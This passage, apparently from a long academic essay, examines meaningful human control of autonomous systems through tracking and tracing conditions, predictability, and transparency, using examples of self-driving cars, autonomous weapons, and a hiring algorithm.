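The tracing condition replaces ownership. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like the drunk driver, who could not control the car when he crashed but could control whether he drank. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier and later actions to several people and the machines between them. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do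 and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

### How each condition can fail alone

The best version of the hospital journey meets both conditions. The car takes the quicker of two routes and drives at the speed limit, but still brakes for pedestrians. If the father recovered and his daughter said so, the car would go back to driving normally. An engineer at the manufacturer knows the circumstances in which all this works, and she knows that people will hold her responsible if it doesn't.

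Tracking fails while tracing still holds if the car has learned to detect the wrong thing and someone is clearly responsible for that flaw. Suppose that in the car's training data, 95 per cent of emergencies came with a raised voice and 95 per cent of ordinary requests did not. A program that measures only loudness would classify 95 per cent of these cases correctly. But it would miss every emergency in which the passenger can only whisper, and it would speed for a family arguing on the way to the cinema. The engineer knows about the flaw, releases the car anyway, and accepts that she will have to answer for it. Her responsibility is easy to trace, but the car responds to volume, not to anyone's reason for hurrying.

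In a case where only tracing fails, the car drives as well as it did in the best version, and the engineer has the test results to prove it. But she believes that passengers took over all responsibility when they accepted the terms and conditions. The woman accepts that she is responsible but wrongly believes the car can drive safely in any weather. So on the night when the weather is too bad for the car, nobody is both able and motivated to keep it off the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe this split of knowledge and felt responsibility between manufacturers and drivers as a likely cause of accidents as well as a problem for assigning blame.

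### Control from a distance

Neither condition requires a person to be near the controls. Suppose the woman has a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the car drives fast into thick fog. She can brake at any time, but she cannot see what lies ahead, and nobody has told her that the car's sensors miss stationary vehicles. She can affect what the car does, but she does not know its limits, and the car does not respond to her reason for travelling, which is to get her father to a doctor alive. An engineer who knew about the sensors and capped the car's speed in fog so that it could stop in time would have meaningful control over the speed, even from another country and without monitoring the car.

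Someone at the controls may still be responsible through tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that steer away from an imminent collision. Pilots normally defer to these systems but may override them, for example if the pilot of the other aircraft has plainly overridden his. If the equipment prevents a pilot from doing what he ought to do in an emergency, he may be responsible for not having checked it, or had someone check it, before take-off. But he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his checks properly, responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

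Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who deliberately commits a crime by launching an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what it does.

This verdict has the odd consequence that whether a weapon is under control depends partly on what its user wants. Suppose that a conscientious commander sends the same weapon to the same place, wrongly believing that it can recognise civilians. It kills the same people, but this time it was not under the commander's control, because it failed to track her reasons. The consequence is less strange if control is supposed to explain responsibility, since the first commander is guilty of the killings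 and the second of negligence at most. But it does mean that nobody can certify a weapon as controllable by examining the weapon alone.

### Whose reasons, and which

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but this requirement does not specify which reasons and people are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make the question more tractable, starting with a model from traffic psychology that John Michon published in 1985. The model divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational control of the wheel and pedals. They consider it not demanding enough as an account of control. Under the model, a car could count as being under a passenger's control merely because it was heading for the place she named, and software could count as a controller as easily as a person could.

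They therefore extend the model with ideas from the philosophy of action, which distinguishes intentions about what to do now from longer-term plans and treats social norms as reasons too. The resulting scale orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour.

| Place on the scale | Example from the hospital journey | Whose reason it typically is |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | The driver's |
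| Manoeuvre | Overtake the slow lorry | The driver's |
| Plan | Reach the hospital quickly | The driver's or passenger's |
| Norm | Keep to the speed limit | Lawmakers' |
| Value | Protect life, including the lives of people in the street | Society's |

More distant reasons are usually more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones. The plan to reach the hospital, for example, is carried out through many small turns of the wheel. A reason's distance depends on its place in this order, regardless of how much time passes before the system acts. A vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command from Earth after a delay of around 14 minutes is therefore still responding to an immediate intention.

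Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to explain what went wrong in a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded very well to its driver's immediate intentions, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no way of detecting that he was unready to intervene and then slowing to a halt in the emergency lane. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, which can follow immediate reasons but fail to follow long-term ones.

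To illustrate this, they propose a highly automated car that follows two rules. It ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, and it responds to the nearest of those that remain. In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home in fog. The car lets her, but swerves when she is about to hit a wreck, because her plan to get home safely is more distant than her intention to keep going straight. In the next story, John reaches the same wreck and would rather not stop to help. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

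John has lost control of his car in the everyday sense, although lawmakers have gained some. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily recommending such cars, and that people can reasonably disagree about which reasons a car should follow. The hospital journey shows how much room there is for disagreement, because the scale sorts reasons by distance, which is a poor guide to their importance. Suppose the road is empty and the car could safely exceed the speed limit. If saving the father's life counts as part of the daughter's plan, the speed limit is the more distant reason and the car must obey it. But if saving his life counts as an instance of society's commitment to protecting life, it is more distant than the speed limit and the car should go faster.

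Kozlovski observes that writers on meaningful human control use "reason" to mean goals, plans, intentions, norms and values alike, and cites the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp on the difference between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when people make mistakes. Suppose the woman tells the car to go to the nearest hospital, not knowing that its emergency department closed last year. A car that tracks her motivating reasons will take her to the closed department, whereas one that tracks her normative reasons will at least alert her to the closure and offer to go to the next hospital.

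Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the framework concern them too. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will satisfy her, but she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If meaningful human control gets its plausibility from theories on which she lacks control, it should adopt their notion of a reason.

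This seems right about where the idea comes from, but it creates two difficulties. The unlawful commander's weapon does not respond to normative reasons, so it would not be under meaningful control, even though she is plainly responsible for the attack. Veluwenkamp raises the other difficulty himself. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, any reason to save the father is equally a reason for everyone. If so, we cannot tell whose reason the car responded to, and tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible. He prefers to use tracing alone for that purpose. Tracing would also identify the commander as responsible, because she understood the weapon and knew she would answer for it. But someone could then be fully responsible for what a system did without having had meaningful control over it, and the concept was supposed to connect the two.

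### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks the tracking condition is false, because people control many things that track no moral reasons. In his example, a colleague with a medical condition is coming to his office and will become ill if the room is cold. Wood then has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but his thermostat cannot detect it. To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to count, he imagines one that learns to keep the room at what feels like 72 degrees to him. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the device cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood says that he controlled the thermostat throughout, and that he was forgetful.

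Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a fairly good answer. The system that has to track reasons includes Wood. If he remembers his colleague, he turns the heating up, and the office as a whole has responded to the moral reason. Their verdict on the unlawful commander also shows that they do not require a device to detect every moral consideration, as long as it responds to its user's relevant reasons. The thermostat meets this condition because it responds to Wood's reason for setting it, his comfort.

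The answer is less good if he can change the setting only in the morning. If he learns about the visit at noon, nothing in the office can respond to his new reason. Wood would presumably still say that he controls the thermostat, since he chose to rely on it knowing he could not adjust it later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should say that he has lost control of the afternoon's temperature, even if he remains responsible for it through tracing. Their description seems more accurate, because he now wants the room warmer and cannot make it so. The disagreement is mostly about whether "control" refers to the decision to start a process or to what happens afterwards.

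Wood mainly objects to their claim that autonomous weapons in unstructured surroundings are not under meaningful control because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. If a thermostat does not have to follow moral reasoning because its user can, Wood can fairly ask why a weapon must. The best answer is that the user can do the reasoning for the weapon only while the facts she relied on still hold. Wood already wants narrow limits on when and where these weapons operate, so his objection changes the explanation more than the practical advice.

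### Does tracking require a moral machine?

A related worry is that only a machine with moral understanding could respond to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, ask whether the condition implies that every AI system should be morally sensitive. Kozlovski invites this worry by describing tracking as requiring an automated car to identify all the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other, and determine what to do. No one would claim that a thermostat does this, and it is a demanding requirement for a car.

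Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system as a whole has to be responsive, not the car alone. People in the system can supply the understanding the car lacks, or designers can arrange the surroundings so that the car doesn't need it. A car that cannot interact safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a separate lane where it never meets them. The hospital car need not be able to recognise a heart attack, because a button could connect the woman to a nurse, who would listen to the symptoms and authorise a faster route.

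The reply works when somebody can supply the missing understanding in time, or when designers can prevent the difficult situation. The nurse can judge whether the father needs to hurry, but she cannot tell the car within half a second that the object in the road is a child and not a bag. For that decision, the car itself must detect and respond to the morally important fact, though it does not need to understand why the fact matters. Tracking therefore requires competent perception from some machines, but it requires moral competence only where people want to delegate moral judgements that they cannot make in advance or supply during the task.

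### When knowledge is spread over many people

The tracing condition requires one person to have both technical and moral understanding, and complex systems rarely have such a person. Kozlovski notes that after an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the candidates for responsibility included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber itself. Simply declaring one of them responsible would not satisfy the condition, because the responsible person needs suitable training and the system has to make it feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

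The burden on one person can be heavy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. She would have to compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, judge whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, and decide how much supervision the mission needed. She would also have to consider whether her staff could switch the drone off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators were. She may be unable to do all this even if an official procedure requires it.

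One response is to loosen the definition of "understanding". Kozlovski asks whether someone needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves, and says that the framework deliberately leaves this vague to fit different settings. The weaker standard is often sensible. The woman needs to know that the car cannot detect stationary vehicles in fog, but not how its software recognises a kerb.

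Someone who is merely "in the position to understand" also meets the definition, so an engineer who could have read the test report but didn't would qualify. This closes some responsibility gaps, since people often blame those who should have known. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to prevent harm by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to intervene, and an engineer who has not read the report will not intervene.

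Dividing responsibility may help more than lowering the standard. Kozlovski distinguishes being accountable, and so open to blame, from being answerable, meaning able to explain or justify what happened. If the hospital car crashes, a safety manager might be able to explain how the company tested it, and the company might owe compensation, without anyone being to blame. That gives victims an explanation and someone to approach. But it does not satisfy the tracing condition, and the responsibility gap remains where blame matters, as in a war crimes trial.

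### One concept or several?

Some critics doubt that meaningful human control is a single concept that these conditions could define. Kozlovski lists Scott Robbins and Jovana Davidovic among writers who treat it as vague and contested, and Wood cites Robbins for the point that each of the three words needs separate explanation. The hospital journey shows why, since "human" might refer to the woman, the engineer or the lawmaker, and "control" might mean the ability to stop the car or the choice to rely on it. What counts as "meaningful" depends on what the control is for. Tracking matters most for preventing harm and tracing for keeping someone responsible, but a system could satisfy both conditions and still fail to respect the people it affects.

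Defenders can reasonably reply that a concept may serve several purposes, as "safety" does, and that tracking and tracing are meant only as necessary conditions. But two people can then agree that weapons must be under meaningful human control and still disagree about every weapon they examine. Anyone who applies the conditions should therefore say whose control is at issue and what it is supposed to achieve.

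### Turning the conditions into requirements

Engineers need something more specific to build and test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and designers, proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. Car makers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic a car can handle. The group's "moral operational design domain" also covers what a system ought to do. A hammer can injure a person, for example, but people ought not to use it that way. Each of the four properties suggests a check, shown here for the hospital car.

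| Property | A possible check |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system should operate, and it stays within them | Ask for the written definition, then simulate journeys at its edges, such as an emergency run past a school |
| People and AI have adequate and compatible representations | Pause a simulated journey without warning, ask the passenger what the car will do next, and compare her answer with its planned route |
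| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | List what she must answer for, and test whether she has the time, information and power to affect each item |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Pick an action from the car's records, find the person whose decision lies behind it, and ask whether she knew she would answer for it |

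The group's second example shows how a system can fail such checks without any accident. An employer asks job applicants to record video interviews, and software scores them on traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The software learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of the applicants who reached it, but neither he nor the applicants learn how the software arrived at the scores. He has the authority to reject the list but no information that would give him a reason to, so his responsibility exceeds his ability. He also hopes to make his staff more diverse, but the software may not track that goal because it learned from the staff he already has.

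The checks on representation and ability yield measurements, while the others depend more on judgement. A manufacturer could define a morally careless domain very precisely and stay within it, and a list of responsible people proves little if nobody has talked to them. The properties seem more useful for finding failures of control than for certifying that control exists.

Later frameworks differ on how much of the tracking the machine itself must do. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as the system recognising and executing human moral intentions, and requires it to perceive its surroundings accurately and produce results that people can verify. This is easier to turn into a specification than a requirement on the whole social system, but it leaves much of the tracking to the machine. Because it refers to intentions, it is also open to Veluwenkamp's objection about the closed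 hospital. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, compares a car's behaviour with its driver's reasons at each level of the scale. For example, a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly should get a lane change that she finds smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines such impressions with measurements of driving. The measurements are needed because a passenger who happened to shout at the car that responds to loudness would feel entirely in control of it, even though it was not responding to her reasons.

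Any test of tracking also needs a correct answer to compare the system's behaviour with, and Kozlovski argues that there may not always be one. Reasons can fail to favour a single option even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose one hospital is five minutes away and another, with a specialist heart unit, is fifteen. A cardiologist might think either choice defensible, and then a tester could not mark either one wrong. The test would instead have to examine whether the car left the choice to the woman, followed a rule that someone had adopted for such cases, or merely went to the first hospital on its list.

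## Predictability: what has to be foreseeable, and how far

The tracing condition requires somebody to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have. But nobody can foresee everything a system will do, and for most purposes nobody needs to. So an account of control has to specify what a person must foresee and how confidently.

A robot lawnmower might drive in a straight line until it reaches a wire buried around the lawn, then turn through some angle and set off again. Its owner can't predict where it will be at ten past three, but she can predict that it will have cut the grass by evening without going into the road. She will be less sure if someone has left a hosepipe on the lawn. A visitor who has never seen the machine can predict hardly anything about it, while an engineer who knows the turning rule and the starting position might work out the whole path.

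Predictability is therefore the degree to which a given person can foresee a system's actions or effects in given circumstances. It also depends on the level of description, since where the mower is at a given moment is harder to predict than whether the grass gets cut. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) makes part of this point about weapons, holding that predictability varies with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the environment, so it is not a fixed quality that can be measured universally.

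How specific a prediction needs to be depends on the decision a person has to make. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), gives the example of a circling anti-radar weapon, like the Harpy. The user can be nearly certain that it will attack only one type of radar. But she does not know which radar it will attack, when, or whether civilians are nearby, so her prediction, though accurate, does not help her judge the risk to civilians. By contrast, the user of an anti-tank weapon that finds five identical enemy tanks in an empty field does not need to know which one it will hit first.

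### Reliability, rules and exact outcomes

The ICRC distinguishes predictability from reliability, which is how consistently a system works as intended. An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable, exploding whenever something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, meaning that the user knows how it works. But it is very unpredictable in the broad sense, which is about knowing what will result, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Better engineering would not solve this, since a mine that never failed would injure more passers-by.

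A system can also be unreliable but predictable. If three in ten matches in an old box fail to light, someone who strikes a hundred of them can still expect about seventy to light.

Predictability also differs from determinism. A deterministic system always responds the same way to the same inputs from the same starting state. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions, including NATO's, which comes close to equating the two. NATO describes an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules "to provide a predictable outcome", and an autonomous system as one whose course of action is "potentially unpredictable". The landmine follows a predetermined rule, but its outcome is unpredictable because the user doesn't know the input.

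Someone who knows all the rules and inputs can still be surprised by the result. Suppose one bookshop's software always charges 1 per cent less than a rival, and the rival's software always charges 30 per cent more than the first shop. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or 1.287, so a £10 book costs about £125 after ten rounds. Each shopkeeper could have predicted her own program's response to any price, but neither would have predicted this increase.

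Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that mathematical proofs of limits on predicting artificial systems go back to the 1950s. One of these, by Henry Gordon Rice, implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially a simple one, but having the code does not guarantee that they can predict what it will do.

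Randomness, on the other hand, need not make the outcome unpredictable. If the mower chose each turn at random, the engineer could no longer calculate its path, but the owner could still expect short grass. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, applies a similar standard to weapons. It argues that only laws of physics are absolutely predictable, so predictability comes in degrees, and what matters is whether a system behaves as people anticipate within the task limits for which it was designed.

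### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes two meanings of "predictable" as applied to military systems. Technical predictability concerns whether a system will perform as well as it did in testing or earlier use, while operational predictability concerns whether people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission.

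Suppose a drone has searched a hundred practice buildings for survivors without hitting a wall. Its makers may have good reason to expect the same performance in similar buildings, so its technical predictability is high. But when it enters a collapsed block of flats, the rescue team can't predict which staircase it will take, because they don't know which ones are still standing. Its operational predictability is therefore low, even if it works perfectly.

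The distinction matters because people often want some operational unpredictability. The rescuers are using a drone that can find its own way because they could not plan a route for it, but they do not want it to fly worse than it did in testing. It is therefore reasonable to demand that autonomous systems be technically predictable, but requiring someone to foresee each action would rule out most useful systems.

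Operational unpredictability does little harm when every action the system might plausibly take is acceptable. It doesn't matter much which staircase the drone takes. But if the drone were armed and some of the rooms contained families, the person sending it in would have to foresee enough to rule out the unacceptable actions, though she still wouldn't need to know which of the acceptable ones it would take. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets a comparable legal standard, under which the user of an autonomous weapon must have "reasonable certainty" about its effects in an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires.

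### Where unpredictability comes from

**Unfamiliar environments.** A system that is predictable in one environment may not be in another. According to the ICRC, an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a driverless car, partly because the air is less varied than a road. Tests help only if they resemble the conditions of use. The program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow would have kept passing tests on similar photographs but failed on a photograph of a wolf without snow. The ICRC adds that testers cannot try every possible input to a complex system or know what percentage of its possible outputs they have seen. Simulations let them try more cases, but they can still miss conditions that nobody thought to include.

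The ICRC and Wood seem to disagree about whether adding sensors reduces these surprises. Wood says that several kinds of sensor, combined with carefully chosen targeting parameters, can make a weapon increasingly predictable. The ICRC says that combining several sensor inputs makes a system more complex and so less predictable. They may both be right, but about different predictions. If Wood's anti-tank weapon fires only when every sensor reading matches a tank, mistaken attacks are less likely, but it is harder to predict whether the weapon will attack a particular tank on soft ground. Wood's claim matters more for protecting civilians, and the ICRC's for planning a mission that depends on hitting that tank.

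**Learning after deployment.** Test results continue to describe a system that learns only before its release, but if it keeps learning in use, they describe an earlier version. Matthias's lift, for example, had changed its own parameters since the manufacturer installed it. Taddeo and Blanchard treat such "adapting capabilities" as one of four essential aspects of autonomous weapons. According to a 2016 French government paper they quote, nobody could realistically program every scenario of a military operation in advance, so a fully autonomous weapon would probably have to teach itself and would therefore be unpredictable.

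The French argument shows why this source of unpredictability is hard to remove. People add learning because they expect circumstances they cannot foresee. A learning system may well handle those circumstances better than a fixed one, but its makers will be less able to predict how.

**Interaction with other systems.** Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, both within a system and between separate systems, can create feedback loops like the one between the bookshops. Swarms are particularly prone to this. A swarm of ten robots contains 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a swarm of fifty contains 1,225, not counting larger groups. Repeated tests of a single robot therefore can't replace a test of the whole swarm. Adding a backup may not help, because extra safeguards can make a system more complex and encourage its operators to check less, according to Spazian and colleagues.

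**Adversaries.** Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a system's weak points. Blanchard and colleagues list two ways of exploiting them. In an adversarial attack, someone designs an input to fool the system, and in data poisoning, someone corrupts the data it learns from. Either can make a good test record misleading. Suppose a camera misidentifies one object in a thousand. If an enemy finds out which object that is, he can put it in front of the camera every time, and the error rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent even though the camera has not changed. Predictability can also help an enemy. If he knows that a weapon never attacks anything shaped like a bus, he can travel by bus. The people responsible for a system therefore need to be able to predict what it will do, but they have good reason to prevent their enemies from doing so.

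### Why limits make a system more predictable

People can't remove these sources of unpredictability, but they can limit how often a system encounters them. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this can help.

*Illustration 1: the number of actions.* Suppose a system gets each action right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets fifty actions right in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 39 per cent. Limiting the system to ten actions reduces the chance of error to about 10 per cent, and limiting it to a single action reduces it to 1 per cent.

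*Illustration 2: time and area.* Suppose unforeseen situations arise at random at an average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every twenty hours. The chance of meeting none in *t* hours is e^(−0.05*t*), which is about 95 per cent over one hour and 61 per cent over ten. If such situations are spread evenly over the ground, a system that covers ten times the area meets them ten times as often, so its chance of meeting none in one hour is also about 61 per cent.

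In both illustrations the system stays the same, but its user can predict more because she has given it fewer chances to do something unexpected. She may need to combine several limits, as the landmine shows. It covers a tiny patch of ground and can act only once, but it may stay active for years.

Limits also leave the system less to do, and they don't help equally with every kind of error. Illustration 1 assumes that errors are independent, but a fault in shared software can cause many errors at once. Suppose such a fault makes the system get all fifty actions wrong on 1 per cent of missions, and it gets every action right on the rest. Each action is still 99 per cent reliable, and the average number of errors per mission is still one half. But the chance of any error on a mission is now only 1 per cent, and a mission that has errors has fifty of them. With independent errors, the chance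 of even three or more on one mission is only about 1.4 per cent.

Limiting the number of actions to ten therefore makes an error less likely if errors are independent. If they come from a shared fault, the chance of an error stays at 1 per cent, but the limit reduces the number of wrong actions from fifty to ten. This second benefit may matter more for weapons, because fifty mistakes in one night could be far worse than the same number spread over fifty nights.

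Illustration 2 also assumes that somebody knows how often unforeseen situations arise. Suppose testers run the system for sixty hours and nothing unexpected happens. If the true rate were 0.05 an hour, the chance of such a run would be about 5 per cent (e⁻³). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05 an hour, but not that it is much lower. This holds only if the trials were like the real mission and the testers would have noticed anything unexpected.

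Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, recommend three kinds of measure that reduce unpredictability or compensate for it. People can restrict the weapon, for example to certain targets, times and places. They can control its surroundings by keeping civilians out while it operates. They can also supervise it and intervene. Supervision may allow an operator to respond when the weapon does something unforeseen, but it does not help anyone foresee what the weapon will do.

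### A known spread and an unknown one

Wood denies that this sort of unpredictability removes control. He compares it to the scatter of a fragmentation weapon, whose user cannot tell where each fragment will go but still controls the weapon. Wind also blows bullets off course, and Wood thinks a notion of control that required fair weather would be odd and unhelpful. If these weapons are under control, a person can control an autonomous weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit.

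This is a good argument against anyone who demands knowledge of the exact outcome. But the user of a fragmentation weapon does know roughly how the fragments spread, because the makers can set off many of these weapons and measure how far the fragments fly. The pattern also stays much the same wherever she uses it, however many people are nearby. She can therefore work out how far from the nearest house she needs to use it.

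An autonomous weapon's errors may have no such pattern, or none that anyone has found. The *Popular Science* article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts an error found in testing with one that testing missed. If testing shows that a camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that mistake. But an infrared sensor might mistake the heat from several radiators close together for people, and if this never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over. Even if the two errors were equally common, soldiers could check the camera's reports near woods, but could only respond to the sensor's error by trusting the system less in general.

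A person has more control when she knows the spread of possible outcomes, because she can change her plan to suit it. If she knows only that something will go wrong about once in a hundred times, she can still decide whether to accept the risk, but she can do little to change it.

Wood could reply that even an unknown spread has limits, since a weapon's range and payload rule out some outcomes however strangely it behaves. Blanchard and colleagues likewise point out that hardware and software limit a system's unpredictability. If the only people within a weapon's reach are enemy soldiers whom its user may lawfully attack, she doesn't need to know much about its errors. The reply works when the worst case is acceptable, but it will seldom help near a town, where the weapon could do things nobody would accept.

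How well a spread is known is also a matter of degree. Blanchard and colleagues recommend judging the "background knowledge" behind a risk estimate, including whether there are relevant data, whether the assumptions are valid, how well people understand the process, and whether experts agree. Two commanders might both put the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle at 1 per cent, one based on thousands of trials in similar terrain and the other on a manufacturer's brochure. The first commander would have considerably more control over the risk.

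### Who answers for what nobody foresaw?

Taddeo and Blanchard think that unpredictability, especially in systems that learn, also undermines responsibility. According to *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023), a reply to their argument, they would allow people to use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could foresee. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that such actions never happen but agrees to answer for them if they do. They consider it permissible with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones.

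The proposal resembles the "blank check" of Champagne and Tonkens and raises the same doubt about whether a volunteer is really to blame. But it is more cautious, because Taddeo and Blanchard do not think volunteering makes it acceptable to use a lethal weapon.

They disagree with Wood less than it first appears, since he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The harder case for both sides is a system that finished learning before launch but has faults nobody has found. Its behaviour is as fixed as a fragmentation weapon's, but nobody has measured it. In a statement that UNIDIR published with a later report of his, Holland Michel said that the ways autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

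If he is right, it becomes hard to assign responsibility. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox of "known unknowns". We may be unable to hold people responsible for a fault they could not specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and this may be a reason to anticipate harm. If this general knowledge is enough for blame, a commander is to blame for every accident, however careful she was. But requiring more than general knowledge would excuse her whenever the fault is new, even if she took no care at all.

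It seems better to judge a commander's decision to deploy the weapon by what she knew at the time, including how much she knew to be uncertain. She is reckless if she releases a barely tested weapon beside a village, even if she could not have predicted the specific fault that killed someone. But if she uses a well-tested weapon for an hour in a place where unknown faults could do little damage, she has probably done all that could reasonably be expected of her.

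*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a case in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures, but the system and its environment still interact unpredictably and produce an unlawful attack. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained gun misfires. Taddeo and Blanchard could fairly answer that such accidents might be rare with guns but common with autonomous weapons, leaving many more victims with nobody to hold responsible. But if frequency is the problem, better testing and narrower limits would reduce it, while having someone volunteer to take responsibility would not make the accidents any rarer.

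### Predictability as a product of other kinds of control

If a system's predictability depends partly on the user and the circumstances, people can create some of it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) builds this idea into a five-element framework drawn from earlier proposals. Wood's example of an anti-tank weapon that mistakes bulldozers for tanks shows how the five elements fit together.

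| Element | What it means | The anti-tank weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing the weapon and the situation | The commander knows about the bulldozer problem and has a recent map of farms and building sites |
| Weaponeering | Matching the weapon and its settings to the target | She requires a match from several sensors |
| Context control | Shaping the circumstances of use | She launches at night, away from the farms, for one hour |
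| Predictability | Being able to foresee what the weapon will do | She expects it to hit tanks and very little else |
| Accountability | Being answerable for the result | Her superiors can ask why she expected this |

In Kwik's framework, awareness informs the choice of weapon and the control of context. Awareness and context control together make prediction possible, and all four contribute to accountability. Treating prediction as the result of earlier steps, rather than predictability as a property of the weapon, lets investigators look for the step that failed when a commander's prediction is wrong.

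That step is often awareness. Kwik lists three ways it fails. The controller may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may not know enough about the situation on the ground. These failures need different remedies, since the commander would not have learned from better training on the weapon that farmers were working through the night.

The framework also suggests a way to check whether a person could predict a system. According to Spazian and colleagues, someone has to consider after an attack whether those responsible reasonably anticipated its effects. Afterwards, people can easily believe that they expected what happened, or that nobody could have expected it. A commander's prediction would be better evidence if she had written it down before the launch, perhaps in an advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes. It would list the objects she expected the weapon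 to strike, the harm she thought possible and her reasons.

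## Transparency: what has to be known, by whom and when

Transparency means that a given person has access, at a given time, to information about what a system is doing, how and why. The same weapon can therefore be transparent to the engineers who tested it and opaque to the commander who launches it. A commander who writes down what she expects the weapon to strike may have to guess if the manufacturer hasn't told her which vehicles it confuses with tanks.

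Suppose an airport scanner X-rays suitcases and diverts suspicious ones to a guard, who opens them. Before buying the scanner, the security manager needs to know what it tends to miss. Once it is in use, the guard needs to know whether it is working. If a knife gets through, an investigator will want to find out why, and a passenger who misses her flight because of a search may ask why the scanner picked her suitcase.

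### Before, during and after

| When | What someone needs to know | Who mainly needs it | At the airport | Purpose of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | What the system can and cannot do | Whoever decides to use it, such as a commander | The manager learns that the scanner often misses ceramic knives | Preventing harm, and giving responsibility a fair basis |
| During use | Its status, and what it will do next | The operator | A display warns the guard that one of the two X-ray sources has failed | Preventing harm |
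| Afterwards | What it did, with what settings, and why | Investigators and the people affected | A log stores each image, the scanner's score and the name of anyone who changed the settings | Keeping someone responsible, and respecting the people affected |

The information people get before using a system affects both what goes wrong and who is responsible. If the seller hid the problem with ceramic knives, the manager is hardly to blame for one that got through, but she probably is if he told her and she did nothing. Sellers therefore have a reason to disclose everything, even in a 600-page manual that no manager will finish. Information in such a manual is available only formally, so it seems fairer to judge the manager by whether she could have found and understood it in the time she had.

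Information during use is useful only to the extent that the operator can act on it. A display that shows the crew of an anti-missile gun what it will fire at next is useful if they have a few seconds to stop it. If they cannot stop it, the display only shows them what is about to happen. A display of every calculation would give them more information but would probably slow them down.

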